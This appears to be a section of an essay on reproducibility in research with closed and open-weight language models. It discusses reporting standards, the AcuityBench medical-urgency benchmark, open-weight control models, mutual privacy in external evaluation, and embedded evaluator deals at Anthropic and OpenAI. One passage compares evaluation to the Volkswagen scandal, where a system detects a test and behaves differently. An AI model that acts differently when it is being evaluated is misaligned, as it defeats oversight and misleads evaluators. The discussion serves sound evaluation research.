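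What makes a comparison reliable depends partly on what the researcher is comparing. A hospital choosing between two products only needs a stable version of each. The size of the difference also matters. A hidden system prompt could easily account for a two-point lead, but it is much less likely to explain GPT-4's lead of more than 30 points over BloombergGPT on PhraseBank.

The table probably overstates how well open-weight models support explanations drawn from behaviour, because weights alone don't reveal whether training rewarded a reassuring tone. In a checklist at the end of their paper, Michaelov and colleagues ask for enough information about a model's design, including its training data, to rule out other explanations.

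They recommend that researchers use an open-weight model whenever possible and justify any use of a closed one. They would let reviewers reject papers that don't. They also say it is generally wrong to choose a closed model just for its reported performance, since that performance is itself in doubt.

### What to report

Researchers who use closed models can at least record exactly what they did. In *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility*, a comment in Nature Reviews Psychology, McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues (2026) recommend standard reporting practices for psychology and a preference for open models.

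*GUIDE-LLM* (Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, 2026) is a reporting standard for the behavioural and social sciences. Its 14 core items include the model's exact version (not just a generic name such as "ChatGPT"), the access date, the settings, the prompts, and whether the model could remember earlier conversations. Token counts and the risk that the model trained on the test materials are optional. That is reasonable for a psychologist who uses a model to sort survey answers, but evaluators of speed or accuracy should report both.

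*AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is an example of a fairly good record. It tested whether 12 models, eight of them closed, could recognize how urgently someone needs medical care. The options were to stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24–48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. The models answered each case in two formats, by choosing one of these labels and by replying freely.

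| Item | Why readers need it | AcuityBench |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model name | One name can cover several versions | Yes, but only one of the eight closed models has a date in its name |
| Query dates | Services change and have faults | 21–22 April 2026 |
| Access route and region | Hosts differ, and distance adds delay | API and provider, but no region |
| Settings | Reasoning effort and output caps affect scores | Temperature of 1 and a cap of 4,096 output tokens, but no reasoning settings |
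| Harness | Prompts and scoring affect results | Full prompts, scoring rules and code |
| Token counts | They help to explain time and cost | No |
| Repeats | One answer may be a fluke | Five per case in each format |
| Raw outputs | Others can rescore them | By email request |
| Open-weight baseline | It can stay fixed when services change | Four models, all hosted by Together AI |

The prompts strongly affected the results. On the 527 cases with one clear answer, Claude Opus 4.7 ranked first when the models chose a label, with 85.3%, but sixth when they replied freely, with 71.9%. Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from eighth with labels to first with free replies. Models tended to sound less urgent in free replies, often suggesting a call to the doctor first and mentioning the emergency department only later. Readers could not have seen these differences in a paper that gave only a model's name and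 its score.

Token counts and times for each request would have explained a discrepancy in the running time that Linzmayer and colleagues report. They say all the experiments took about 12 hours without any requests running in parallel. But 914 cases, five repeats, two formats and 12 models make 109,680 requests, or one every 0.4 seconds, which is too fast for a series of written medical replies. If the 12 models ran side by side, each request could have taken 4.7 seconds on average, which is more plausible. The discrepancy doesn't affect the accuracy scores, but it makes the 12-hour figure unreliable for estimating the models' speed.

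Publishing the raw outputs would help explain missing answers. Claude Opus 4.7 has results for only 167 of the 170 borderline cases, where doctors accepted either of two neighbouring labels. In the other three, the model may have refused, run out of tokens or written its label in an unexpected format.

Saved replies would also let other researchers score the free-reply results again with a new judge. GPT-4.1, a closed model, judged how urgent each reply sounded. It agreed with one human rater on 75% of a sample of replies and with another on 84%, while the humans agreed with each other on 73%, so it seems to have judged about as well as a person. But once OpenAI retires GPT-4.1, nobody will be able to repeat its scoring, even for the open-weight models.

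Evaluators can use a fixed copy of an open-weight model as a control. Suppose a closed model scores 85% in April and 80% in October. If the open-weight model's score also falls by five points, the test software has probably changed. If its score stays the same, a change in the closed service is the more likely cause.

This works best when the researchers run the copy themselves, because a hosting company can change which model it serves. Most of the suspected changes in the monitoring study were on hosted open-weight models, and Together AI once redirected requests for one Mistral model to another. Michaelov and colleagues are therefore too optimistic when they suggest that companies hosting open-weight models also solve the versioning problem. Linzmayer and colleagues likewise have a weaker control than they would have had with their own copies.

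### What reporting cannot repair

Even a complete record contains only what the researcher could see. The provider supplies the model's name, and without attestation researchers can't link that name to particular weights. They also can't rerun a test once the provider has retired the model, however complete the record is.

Testing a model through its API doesn't show how the API differs from the product that people use. Linzmayer and colleagues point out that millions of people ask chatbots about their health every day. Most of them presumably use an app, which may add a system prompt, memory or web search. AcuityBench's results may therefore differ from the advice that patients get.

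Contamination is another problem that reporting can't solve. All 914 cases come from public datasets. Doctors wrote new labels for 667 of them for the study, so a model trained on the original datasets could not have memorized those labels. It may still have seen the cases, and the other 247 kept labels based on the original datasets.

Good reporting can even make contamination worse, because developers can train on the questions and answers that researchers publish.

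Finally, a record doesn't show what caused a result. The tendency to sound less urgent in free replies could come from a model's training or, for the closed models, from something else in the service. Outsiders don't have the access needed to find out.

### Deeper access for selected evaluators

Developers can give a few evaluators more access than everyone else. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, explain why this is difficult for both sides. Developers want to protect their weights, designs and training data, but evaluators need some of this information. Evaluators want to protect their questions and methods, but a developer may want to watch their work to check that they stay within the agreed limits.

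A mutual privacy problem exists when the developer and the evaluator each want to hide something the other needs. If only one of them does, the problem is one-sided and probably easier to solve.

Bucknall and colleagues think that most proposals neglect the evaluator's side. They compare the risk to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software in some of the company's cars recognized the official test from signs such as speed and steering-wheel position, and weakened the emission controls the rest of the time. An AI developer would not need software to detect a test, because it usually knows when one is taking place and controls the servers. Some developers promise not to keep certain customers' requests, but it is unclear whether this promise covers outside evaluations or whether evaluators could verify it.

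Bucknall and colleagues discuss three possible solutions:

- A trusted intermediary could see everything and tell each side only what it needs to know. The developer would have to give up some control, and both sides would have to trust the intermediary.
- Cryptography could in principle prove that a provider has not logged an evaluator's requests. They know of no existing method that does this.
- Protected areas on chips could hide the model and the test from the other side. An early demonstration could only run benchmarks, and it revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator.

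Some improvements would be easier. A developer could give each version an arbitrary identifier, so that evaluators know whether customers get the version they tested. It could also let evaluators see token probabilities under a contract that forbids using them to work out the model's design.

Letting evaluators keep their methods secret also has drawbacks. Nobody can judge the quality of methods they can't see, so Bucknall and colleagues suggest that an independent body could accredit evaluators. A developer may also know best how to test its model. After METR, a nonprofit evaluator then called ARC, audited one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic said it could have helped more if it had known the approach in advance. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers can offer more access and information without seeing the tests. Evaluators might then spend time rediscovering what the developer already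 knows, but they may consider independence worth the extra time.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both announced closer arrangements with outside evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) says that six METR staff now have access similar to an employee's, and compares them to examiners who work inside a bank. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announces agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which test AI models or study how they work.

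| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| What evaluators can see | Much of what employees can see | What falls within each assessor's agreed scope |
| Who may publish | METR, with no veto for Anthropic | Each assessor, independently |
| What the company may do | Require narrow redactions | Redact confidential information and request delays |

Anthropic's terms look more favourable to the evaluator, but they apply only to METR. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

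Delaying a report can do as much harm as redacting it. OpenAI went from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra between September and November 2026, so a report held back for two months could appear after the model's successor. Redactions do less harm when the report marks them, because readers who can see that a passage is missing can allow for it.

Both arrangements should reduce the credit assignment and information restriction problems for the evaluators themselves. They may do less to protect the evaluators' privacy, because a company can more easily observe people who work inside its systems. Bucknall and colleagues also warn that evaluators have little bargaining power under voluntary agreements, because a developer that dislikes their terms can refuse to take part.

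### Does this help other researchers?

Most researchers will never have this kind of access, so they can't repeat an embedded evaluator's experiment and have to trust the report. That is better than relying on the developer alone, and OpenAI's four assessors could check one another's findings where their scopes overlap. But the results still aren't reproducible in the sense Rogers wants.

Evaluators' research questions may also differ from those of other researchers. In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) were concerned about safety research, so they studied what access outsiders need for it. A psychologist who wants to know why a model gives certain survey answers can't expect METR to investigate.

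If their agreements allow it, embedded evaluators could publicly confirm that customers get the version that earned the advertised scores, or publish what share of a public benchmark was in the training data. They could do either without revealing the weights or the data.

Open-weight models are already a better option for studying internal mechanisms, even for researchers without expensive chips. Michaelov and colleagues point to the National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States and a similar project in Europe, which give researchers free access to the internal states of widely used open-weight models. A researcher could use either project to look for the part of a network that represents medical urgency. Other researchers could check the finding, though it might not apply to Claude or GPT.
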